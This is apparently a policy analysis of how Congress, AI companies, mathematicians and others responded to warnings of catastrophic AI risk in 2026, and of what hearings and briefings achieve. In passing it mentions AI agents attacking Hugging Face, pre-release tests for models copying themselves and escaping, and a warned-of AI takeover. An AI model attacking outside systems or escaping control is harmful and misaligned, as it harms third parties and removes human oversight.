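Only the president can formally declare a national emergency in the United States, as Gioino (2026) explained in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration lets the president use special powers that Congress has written into other laws, but he has to name the ones he is relying on. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, has counted more than 120 such powers. One lets the president shut down radio stations, and another, in a 1977 law on economic sanctions, lets him block dealings with foreigners over a threat that comes largely from abroad.

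Declaring an emergency does not give the US president a general power to do whatever the danger seems to require. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, because no law authorised it. Congress wrote most of today's emergency powers before frontier models existed, so a president who wanted to pause AI development would have to stretch an old law to cover it and defend that interpretation in court.

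An emergency declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents often do. They have renewed President Carter's 1979 declaration on Iran for more than 45 years. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

A president can also act on AI without declaring an emergency. Biden's 2023 order, which made developers report to the government, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry. An emergency declaration also would not necessarily restrain AI companies. In January 2025 Trump declared a national energy emergency, partly to meet new technology's demand for power.

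Special sittings are legally simpler because the Constitution lets the president summon Congress on "extraordinary occasions", as Truman did in 1948, and the leaders of each chamber largely control its calendar.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher and gave up his equity. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). He put the chance of this at 10%. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, researchers who were staying at Anthropic, publicly backed him.

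Many signatories of the open letters since 2015 had said much the same as Coxon. But Sam Silverman, a technology policy adviser, said this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. If he was right, very few of the earlier warnings had reached the people they were meant for. Politicians were also more prepared to listen to Coxon because OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

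Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, shared posts that questioned whether Coxon had coordinated his warning with non-profits that give to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI policy, described the calls for government regulation as "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. He had given up money to speak, which makes a financial motive unlikely but doesn't rule out a political one.

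On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever its rivals did.

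Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed, and Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Their support answered the common objection that no company can slow down while its competitors carry on. But evaluators can only report what a company is doing, and none of the three men had yet promised to slow down by a stated amount or said who would check.

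### Requests for Congress to stay in session

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wrote on 9 September that Congress should hold a special session on AI and the country's future.

Two days later Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was circulating a letter asking Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, to bring the House back at once and keep it in session until Congress had advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards" (Solender, 2026, *Scoop*). The letter named bills from both parties that were ready for debate, including one that would require a way for humans to shut AI systems down. It also described future children reading a history called "Why Congress Slept", probably written by an AI. Liccardo had three co-signers when the letter leaked. By 16 September it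 had 107 signatures, all from Democrats, or about half of the party's members in the House (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*).

In his main reply, on CNN on 13 September, Johnson told lawmakers not to panic and said that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race to China, which he called "a threat to every single American". He wanted solutions, but said that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" and that the job had "got to be done right", according to Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*.

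Two days later he gave reporters further reasons, which Shutt recorded in *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability*. He said that a bipartisan task force had produced a 273-page report on AI in December 2024, so Congress would not be "caught flat-footed". He also said that Congress could not yet turn the report's recommendations into law, because "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like". He explained that lawmakers were not inside the laboratories and that the technology had moved many steps beyond the report. He thought the companies should police themselves, and said, "If they want to slow it down, they should."

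Johnson was right that Congress lacked information, but Congress could have required the companies to supply it, as Casper and colleagues had recommended. He also ignored the competition between the companies when he suggested they could simply slow down. That competition was why their employees had asked for the government's help in July.

President Trump rejected the idea that the situation was out of hand. He replied on his own social network on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. He had previously said he favoured kill switches and some other safety measures, while warning that burdensome regulation could make America lose its lead.

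The House left on 16 September for seven weeks, a day earlier than planned. Its leaders were weighing other things besides AI. Their majority was at risk in November, and they wanted vulnerable members at home campaigning. Leaving early also avoided a vote on impeaching the defence secretary, which Thomas Massie, a Republican, could have forced on Thursday. Republican leaders had been playing down the chance of AI legislation since at least 2 September, according to Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work* (2026). Coxon resigned six days later, so his warning and the letter came after the leaders had more or less decided.

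Trump did not summon Congress for the special session that Luna wanted, but the calls did change what Democrats promised to do later. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, said AI would be a priority for the party, and members began to discuss a select committee on AI for 2027. A select committee is a temporary panel on one subject. It would help because, according to The Straits Times, responsibility for AI is scattered across committees that seldom work together. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will be able to keep these promises from January.

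### The mathematicians' letter to the Royal Society

On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who were Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. According to the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, none had any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the AI industry.

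Eight days earlier, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, accused the company of copying an approach that he and a colleague at Anthropic had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

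Times Higher Education quoted the letter at length. The signers judged that models from OpenAI and Anthropic now worked "at the level of the top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject", and might become superhuman within a similarly short time. They thought it "highly likely" that the models were about as strong in other technical fields, such as cybersecurity and developing biological and chemical agents. They therefore refused to dismiss the warnings of former AI company employees as hype. They called the situation an emergency and asked the Royal Society to use its influence to tell the government and the media this, because it might be too late by the time the emergency was obvious to the public.

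*Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog by the Oxford mathematician Ben Green, explained why mathematicians should speak up. People often ask whether talk of extinction is just marketing. Mathematicians can read a model's proof and judge how hard the problem was without trusting the company that built the model, and few other scientists can test a model's ability so directly.

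This is good evidence about mathematics but weaker evidence about other fields, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof with almost no computation, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Hacking is similar, since an attacker soon finds out whether a break-in has succeeded, but someone developing a biological weapon has to run slow experiments with real materials. Whether great ability would lead to loss of control depends on what goals the models pursue and how well people can supervise them, and mathematicians have no special knowledge of either.

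The change of mood among mathematicians was still striking. In June more than 150 of them had backed the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities, The Straits Times reported in *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*. The two groups may hardly have overlapped, so this does not show that individuals changed their minds. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, raised a different concern, writing that the companies' rush to solve famous problems threatened the discipline itself. They wanted to protect human understanding and did not focus on extinction.

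The organisers invited other mathematicians to sign the letter to Nurse, and by 17 September almost 200 researchers had done so. The Royal Society does not appear to have replied in public. It has some 1,800 Fellows and Foreign Members, so the original 42 were less than 3% of them, and a president might well hesitate to declare an emergency on behalf of the rest. Nurse could still have asked a panel of Fellows from several fields to examine the claim about other kinds of research, the part of the letter that most needed checking. It is not publicly known whether he passed the mathematicians' view to ministers in private.

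### Sanders's speech of 2 December

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a national emergency. He spoke of lost jobs, threats to privacy and democracy, and children addicted to screens, but said he was more concerned about the effect of advanced AI on "the very future of the human race". In the text he posted, which NDTV Profit reprinted, Sanders reminds senators that he is no expert and relies heavily on the authority of others, quoting Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's chief scientist and several other researchers.

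The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, written by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would forbid companies to build AI more capable than people, and would halt other advanced AI development until new safety rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and has not moved since.

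Bernie Sanders's speech on AI changed no law, and no vote followed it, though some headlines could give the impression that he had performed a legal act, including the one on Giella (2026), *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He didn't need a formal declaration for what he wanted, since Congress can pass a pause or a ban as an ordinary law. A declaration would have given more power to Trump, who has shown no wish to use it for that purpose.

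The speech also made public opinion seem more united than it is. Sanders cited polls in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 81% thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI, as well as successful local votes against data centres in November. People can oppose data centres and want more regulation without fearing extinction. Giella mentions a more relevant Politico poll, in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but people who see that risk don't necessarily support a ban.

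He was speaking in a week of mixed signals from the industry. On the Monday, Amodei had written that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Common Dreams overstated this by calling it a halt. Amodei also wanted a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, which others in the industry immediately attacked. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, favoured "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people, and wanted companies to prove their safeguards before passing each new level of capability. On the Tuesday, Amazon released a large model that anyone can download and modify, as Phillips (2026) noted in *Call Me A Radical*. Amazon cannot recall the copies if someone later finds that they are dangerous.

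Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, treated the speech as part of a plan for the 2028 presidential race, and reported that Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, had backed similar proposals. Sanders is due to chair the committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which will let him hold hearings, but his bill went to the Commerce Committee, which he does not lead. Trump could veto the bill if it passed both chambers.

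### Who was asked, and what they could do

| Call | Asked of | Could they grant it? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna's special session, 9 September | Congress | Yes, through its leaders, or the president could summon it | No special session |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | AI companies and governments | Companies could slow their own work | Rivals agreed in public; Anthropic later delayed one model by at least six weeks |
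| Liccardo's letter, 16 September | Speaker Johnson | He controlled the House's calendar, but could not pass a law alone | The House left a day early |
| Mathematicians' letter, 16 September | President of the Royal Society | He could speak, but not regulate | No known public reply |
| Sanders's speech, 2 December | Congress | Yes, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote | No vote |

Liccardo's letter was the clearest test, because it asked Johnson to keep the House in Washington, which he could do that week. Johnson refused. Liccardo and his co-authors can hardly have expected him to agree so close to an election, but their public request at least made him explain himself. They had few other options, because members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing or compel a witness to attend, as The Next Web pointed out after an earlier letter to Johnson.

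The most concrete result in the table is the delay by Anthropic, which Amodei runs. It shows that a company will sometimes restrain itself when its chief executive is already convinced, but it is not evidence that an emergency call can persuade someone who isn't. Two weeks after Johnson asked the companies to police themselves, Trump signed his voluntary pact with them, which was much closer to what Johnson wanted than to what Liccardo wanted.

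### For and against calling it an emergency

The best argument for calling AI an emergency is that it could make governments act faster. A legislature's normal procedures can take years, and if recursive self-improvement can happen faster than that, a government that follows them may act too late. Lawmakers do move fast when they believe there is an emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took about six weeks to pass the Patriot Act, a long law that expanded the government's surveillance powers. Calling a subject an emergency can also get it onto a crowded agenda. In September 2026 the number of signatures on Liccardo's letter rose from 4 to 107 in five days, though Coxon's warning and the approaching election probably helped.

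The Patriot Act is also the standard example of overreach. The National Security Agency later relied on it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised this. Johnson's worry about hasty rules was therefore reasonable, but it was not tested in 2026 because Congress passed no emergency AI law. Congressional leaders stayed calm despite the talk of panic on Capitol Hill. Lawmakers could also urge caution and still support action. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking", had co-sponsored the bill for a shutdown mechanism.

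Emergency language can also fail to produce policy. In May 2019 the British House of Commons approved a non-binding motion declaring a climate emergency. The next day the government's official climate advisers published their recommendation for a target of net zero emissions by 2050, which they had been working on for months, and in June Parliament made the target legally binding. The motion may have helped ministers to accept the advice quickly, but it was not the source of the policy.

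Some of the people the warnings were meant to persuade lost confidence in the person giving them. A senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, partly so that other members' staff would not have to spend time learning about it. One lawmaker's view is weak evidence about Congress as a whole, but it shows that a politician can doubt the emergency and still want somebody to look into it.

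Credibility may become a larger problem over time. If Coxon's estimate of 10% is exactly right, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving to the end of the decade, and if it does, many people will conclude that he was wrong. Some warnings cover a much shorter period. Sanders quoted Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months if progress stays on its fastest path. If that year passes without a takeover, opponents of the bill will remind the Senate of the warning, even though the risk may have been real.

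Nobody has measured how large this effect is for AI. None of the experiments on expert warnings tested the word "emergency", and in the 2026 responses the effect of the word can't be separated from the effects of the party, the timing or the size of the request. An experiment could easily show two groups the same request, calling the situation an emergency in one version and a serious risk in the other, and compare how many people support it and how much they trust the author.

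Lawmakers can reduce the danger of overreach by making an emergency rule expire unless they vote to keep it. This would suit AI, because both the danger and the evidence may look very different in two years. But the protection is weaker than it sounds. Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005.

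## What have public hearings achieved?

Legislators can hold a hearing on AI even if they doubt that it is an emergency, because a hearing commits them to very little. A US congressional committee may hold one to gather opinions on a bill, conduct an investigation, check on a government programme or decide whether a problem needs a law, according to Williams College's *How to Find U. S. Congressional Committee Hearings*.

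### What a hearing can do

Most witnesses come willingly, but a committee can subpoena those who refuse. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spent four months in prison in 2024 for ignoring a subpoena. Deliberately lying to Congress is also a crime. Committees usually publish the testimony, so anyone can quote it back to a witness years later. Members can also send witnesses further questions to answer in writing. By choosing a subject, a committee's leaders show agencies, companies and journalists what they care about. If they are preparing a bill, they can test its wording on the people it would affect.

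Time is the most obvious limit. In the House, members usually get five minutes each to question the witnesses, and many spend part of it making a speech. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses, so it can largely decide what the committee hears. No one is required to act after a hearing, even if witnesses have warned that a technology might kill everyone.

### What political scientists have found

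The best evidence on the effects of hearings concerns government agencies. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, collected 14,431 criticisms of American agencies from inspectors' reports, official lists of management problems and newspaper editorials. He checked whether Congress held a hearing on each one within a year, and whether the same criticism reappeared the following year. Criticisms that received a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. That amounts to about 47 fewer repeated criticisms a year, when about 239 were recurring. Some criticisms may have disappeared only because editorial writers lost interest, and committees may have picked problems that agencies were about to fix anyway.

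A newer study measured performance in money. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, looked at improper payments, such as Medicare paying for treatment that a patient didn't need. These came to $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year, and both parties want less of them. In simplified form, their main equation was:

*improper payment rate = agency effect + year effect + β × hearing this year + γ × years since the last hearing + error*

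The agency and year effects work like the county and year effects in Healy and Malhotra's study of disaster spending. β measures how much the rate changes in the year an agency's officials testify, and γ measures how much it changes with each year after that. The rate tended to rise at first, probably because officials looked harder for mistakes, and then fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year. For individual programmes, it fell by about 0.17 points a year. The average rate in 2021 was 5.9%, so Ban and Hill considered the effect real but small.

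The paper's other calculations make the size of the effect less certain. Assuming one lasting drop after a hearing, instead of a gradual decline, gives a drop of 1.5 points, a quarter of the 2021 average. A method that avoids comparing agencies with others that had already been through a hearing shows no substantial effect, though with a wide margin of error.

Congress sets agencies' budgets and can rewrite the laws they work under, which gives officials a reason to listen. It has less power over private companies. These results suggest that a committee would have more success pressing the American testing centre to resume publishing its assessments than pressing OpenAI to slow down.

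Members of Congress also have an electoral incentive to grandstand in hearings. In *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, Park (2023) studied more than a million statements from 12,821 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. She paid online workers to compare pairs of paragraphs and choose the one that sounded more like grandstanding, which included praising or attacking people and asking questions meant to embarrass a witness. Machine-learning models then used scores based on these choices to rate the remaining statements. When members grandstanded more, their vote share tended to rise at the next election. Voters did not reward effective lawmaking, but organised donors gave more money to effective lawmakers.

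Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) found somewhat more grandstanding in hearings that discussed a problem without considering a particular solution. These hearings scored 0.65 points higher for grandstanding than hearings on a proposed solution and 1.4 points higher than hearings on how an existing policy was working. The gaps are small if the scores use the same 100-point scale as Park's study, as seems likely. Hearings on science and technology had the lowest scores of any subject.

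Members are most tempted to make speeches before their committee has a bill, but a committee that waits for a bill before holding hearings on AI risk may miss its best evidence. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, which uses data on 74,077 hearings from 1961 to 2018, found that committees look for more analytical evidence while they are still exploring a subject. Once they have a bill, they turn to witnesses who can help it pass.

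None of these studies measured whether hearings cause Congress to pass laws. That would be hard to establish, because committees often hold hearings on bills their leaders already intend to pass.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

The best-known hearing on AI took place on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened it by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The three witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and critic of the industry. Each made quite specific proposals, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

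| Witness | New agency? | Before release | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes, to license models above a set level of capability | Tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself and escaping | Independent audits, and power to withdraw a licence |
| Marcus | Yes, at cabinet level | A safety review like the one for new drugs | Power to recall products, and money for safety research |
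| Montgomery | No, existing regulators should do the work | Assessments of the impact of high-risk uses | Disclosure of training data, and notice to people dealing with an AI system |

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everybody, and to propose two or three reforms in plain English. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licences. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham among four senators from both parties who supported a new AI agency at the hearing.

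Thirteen senators attended and had seven minutes each, so a full round of questions could last only about an hour and a half. They asked about elections, copyright, local newspapers, privacy and whether OpenAI had trained a system on Garth Brooks's songs. Graham left Altman one minute to explain how AI could change warfare.

The May 2023 Senate hearing on AI barely addressed catastrophic risk. Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Blumenthal gave Altman a chance to respond. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but did not mention extinction. Two weeks later he signed the Statement on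 AI Risk, which explicitly mentioned the risk of extinction from AI.

The hearing influenced the legislation senators wrote. In June 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced a bill to make clear that AI companies could not use Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Several senators had raised the issue at the hearing. Hawley tried to pass the bill without a formal vote that December, but Ted Cruz blocked it, as any single senator could by objecting.

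In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a broader law, with an independent body to license advanced models. Ban and colleagues quote Blumenthal as saying at a later hearing that he could tie its proposals to "specific comments made by Sam Altman or others who have testified before". This is unusually direct evidence that testimony affected a proposal, though Congress did not enact the framework.

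Altman had changed his position by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025. He said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company could release a model (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025). Republicans now controlled the Senate, and the hearing was about beating China. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. Executives from Microsoft and two other companies joined Altman in asking for light regulation (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

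Altman could argue that he had never wanted licences for the models of 2023, since he had told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was for much more powerful systems. But the change also suited his company, which had more to lose from regulation and faced a Senate less inclined to impose it. The 2023 transcript at least let journalists and senators confront him with his earlier statements.

By 2026 the American government was examining some models before release, though not under a licensing law. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials over GPT-5.6. The administration later reviewed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Altman called that process voluntary and that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for such reviews.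 A company might not feel free to refuse, because the government had already forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The arrangement resembles part of what Altman proposed in 2023, but it lacks the public standards and independent audits he asked for. It also came from the White House three years later, after models had become much more capable, so the hearing probably deserves little of the credit.

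### The Senate's closed forums and its roadmap

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader in 2023, thought the usual hearings would be too slow for AI. Between September and December, he and three colleagues from both parties held nine "AI Insight Forums", each with a panel of invited speakers. Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came to the first. When Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone on the panel raised a hand.

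The forums were closed to the public, and at the first one senators could not question the speakers directly. Hawley, who did not attend, called it a giant cocktail party for big technology companies. The organisers published written statements from many of the speakers, but the speakers could not press one another for answers in public, as Marcus had pressed Altman.

The forums left more time to discuss catastrophic risk. The eighth, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios", and senators heard from leading researchers on both sides of the main disagreement. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had both signed the pause letter, while Andrew Ng thought doomsday fears far-fetched.

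In May 2024, after nine forums, Schumer's group published a roadmap that left the writing of bills to the Senate's committees. The group endorsed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence, but was much more cautious about catastrophic risk. It encouraged the committees to define artificial general intelligence and study how likely and how dangerous it would be before developing a policy.

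A year later Congress had approved nothing close to $32 billion and had passed no law on frontier models. It did pass the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 and made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That law had its own sponsors, and victims had campaigned for it. After the Republicans' victory in November 2024, Schumer lost control of the Senate's agenda and with it his best chance of putting the roadmap into effect.

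### Insiders in 2024 and a roundtable in 2026

Blumenthal and Hawley continued to hold hearings, and on 17 September 2024 they heard from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a researcher who had recently resigned from the company. An opinion article in TIME quotes much of their testimony. Toner said that the leading companies were entirely serious about building artificial general intelligence, and that many prominent people in the field thought it could, at worst, lead to human extinction. Saunders said there had been long periods when he and hundreds of other OpenAI employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

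Hawley valued these witnesses because they had less reason than company executives to give an overly favorable account. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced a bill to protect employees who report dangers at AI companies. Other whistleblowers were already asking for such protection before the hearing, so the hearing was at most one of several causes of the bill.

The subcommittee may have learned a great deal from the 2024 hearing, but the hearing seems to have reached few people outside the room, even in Congress. Two years later, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a technology policy adviser said that most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time.

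In April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Roundtables are less formal than hearings and usually don't involve sworn testimony. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model it was limiting to selected customers because it appeared able to hack into banks and government agencies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

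Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress neglected national security. Spencer Overton, a law professor, reminded members that voters were relying on them, rather than the companies, for protection.

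AP reported that members also raised fake pornography, the war with Iran, the climate and chatbots' access to government data. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt common-sense safeguards.

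Frost has been right so far. The House went home in September without acting on AI, and the roundtable has not led to any law. The discussion showed that worry about catastrophe had spread to Republicans who were not known for it. But the subcommittee had no bill to consider, and its members raised such varied concerns that writing one would have been hard.

### The UN, the House of Lords and New York

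Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026. The Council has much more formal power than a Senate subcommittee because it can pass resolutions that bind every member state. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The United States is a permanent member, and its representative had told the Council a year earlier that the country rejected global governance of AI.

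The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told it that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported creating a new UN body for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI's risks and opportunities, along with a yearly meeting of governments, but neither has any power over companies or states. Guterres's own advisers had recommended both, so they can't be traced to the Council meeting.

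The House of Lords held two substantial debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one of which covered a possible international moratorium. The source for this is *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026), an opinion piece in The Spectator Australia from ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban. In a Lords debate, peers make speeches and a minister has to reply, but nobody questions outside witnesses. The minister replied that month that experts still disagreed, and did not commit the government to any action.

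An amendment to give the government emergency powers over AI came before Parliament in March. The debates may have helped recruit supporters for it, but ControlAI had been lobbying lawmakers since well before January and could have prompted the interest in both the debates and the amendment. The government made its larger spending commitments in the autumn, after the attack on Hugging Face.

The New York City Council, which held a hearing on AI risk in October 2026, has far less power over frontier models than Parliament or Congress. It can regulate how employers and city agencies use AI. Since 2023, a city law has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Researchers who checked 391 employers found that only 18 had posted one, partly because the law lets employers decide whether it covers their software. The council could pass a similar law on AI safety,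 but the largest developers have their headquarters in other states. Its hearing is more likely to matter as publicity or as a source of evidence for state legislators.

### Do hearings about an actual event achieve more?

Nearly all of these sessions were about harm that might happen, while other hearings examine something that has already gone wrong. The Lugar Center, a Washington think tank that tracks congressional oversight, makes a related distinction between policy hearings and investigative hearings. One would expect investigations to get more done, because there are victims, a company or agency to blame and a particular fault to correct.

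The hearings on Firestone tyres are a good example of what public hearings can achieve. In the summer of 2000 Americans learned that failed Firestone tyres had killed more than a hundred people. Congress held hearings in September, and that autumn it passed a law requiring manufacturers to report accident claims to the road safety agency, which had to set up a system for analysing them by mid-2002. The agency was slow to do so. After a House subcommittee criticised its head in 2002, it finished the first phase within nine months, and two years later it ordered the first recall based on the new data, according to Feinstein. The law's reporting requirement was much like the incident reporting that many people now want for AI.

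The nearest equivalent in AI is a Senate hearing on 16 September 2025, where parents described how chatbots had encouraged their children to harm or kill themselves. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was developing a way to estimate users' ages and give teenagers a more restricted service. Six weeks later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The day after that, Character.AI, which the parents had criticised, said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. No hearing on catastrophic risk has been followed so quickly by product changes.

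The companies might have made the same changes without the Senate hearing, though, since parents had already sued both of them and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry the week before. They also gave up fairly little, because limiting teenage users is a smaller sacrifice than pausing the development of new models.

Hearings about harm to real people don't always lead to a law either. In January 2024 senators questioned the heads of several social media companies in front of families whose children had been harmed online. Senator Lindsey Graham told Mark Zuckerberg that he had blood on his hands. That July the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it.

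An Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in October 2026 after an incident, but it is too early to know what this will achieve. Australian governments have undertaken to respond to Senate committee reports within three months and to House of Representatives committee reports within six, but they often miss those deadlines. A response can also simply reject the recommendations.

On this evidence, hearings about events seem to get more concrete results, but most of the difference may come from the events themselves and from how modest the requests are. Feinstein's method could help separate these causes. Researchers could list AI incidents, note which a legislature examined within a year, and check whether similar failures were less common afterwards at the companies involved. They would need a fairly complete list of incidents, which compulsory reporting could supply.

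Even if investigations do work better, legislators cannot rely on them to prevent a catastrophe, because they begin after the harm. They help against catastrophic risk only if smaller accidents with the same causes come first. The attack on Hugging Face may have been such an accident. A committee investigating it could ask OpenAI what had failed and require proof that the problem had been fixed. Both points are easier to settle than whether AI will one day destroy humanity.

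## What have private briefings and official advice achieved?

Legislators at a public hearing have only a few minutes, and they have little to gain from admitting in front of an audience that they don't understand the subject. In a private briefing, they can ask what a language model is, ask again if the answer made no sense, and leave unconvinced without anyone accusing them of ignoring a warning. The expert can also speak more freely about secret information and about how much is still unknown.

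Because these briefings are private, outsiders can seldom find out what an official heard, or whether the adviser had an interest in the answer. Briefers do not normally testify under oath, there may be no rival expert in the room to correct them, and usually nobody publishes a record. In a letter that UK Parliament published after the attack on Hugging Face, a committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. The committee also raised a concern about the appointment of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to a global lobbying role. The appointment doesn't show that his advice was slanted, but most of what an adviser tells a prime minister stays private, so the public can't check.

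### Does informing officials change what they do?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Brazil, where Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs in response. They valued large studies more than small ones, but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

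The other experiment measured whether mayors acted on what they were told. The researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session about sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to collect more tax. More than a year later, about a third of the municipalities in the comparison group were sending such letters. Informing the mayor raised that share by 10 percentage points, a large effect for a single inexpensive meeting.

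Reminder letters were easy for a mayor to adopt. Trials had shown that they worked, they didn't need a national law, and the money arrived while he was still in office. Officials briefed on catastrophic AI risk hear about a disaster that has never happened and remedies that nobody has tested against it. Many of those remedies need a new law or another country's agreement. The Brazilian result is therefore a better guide to small administrative measures, such as adding AI incidents to an existing duty to report cyberattacks, than to a ban on superintelligence.

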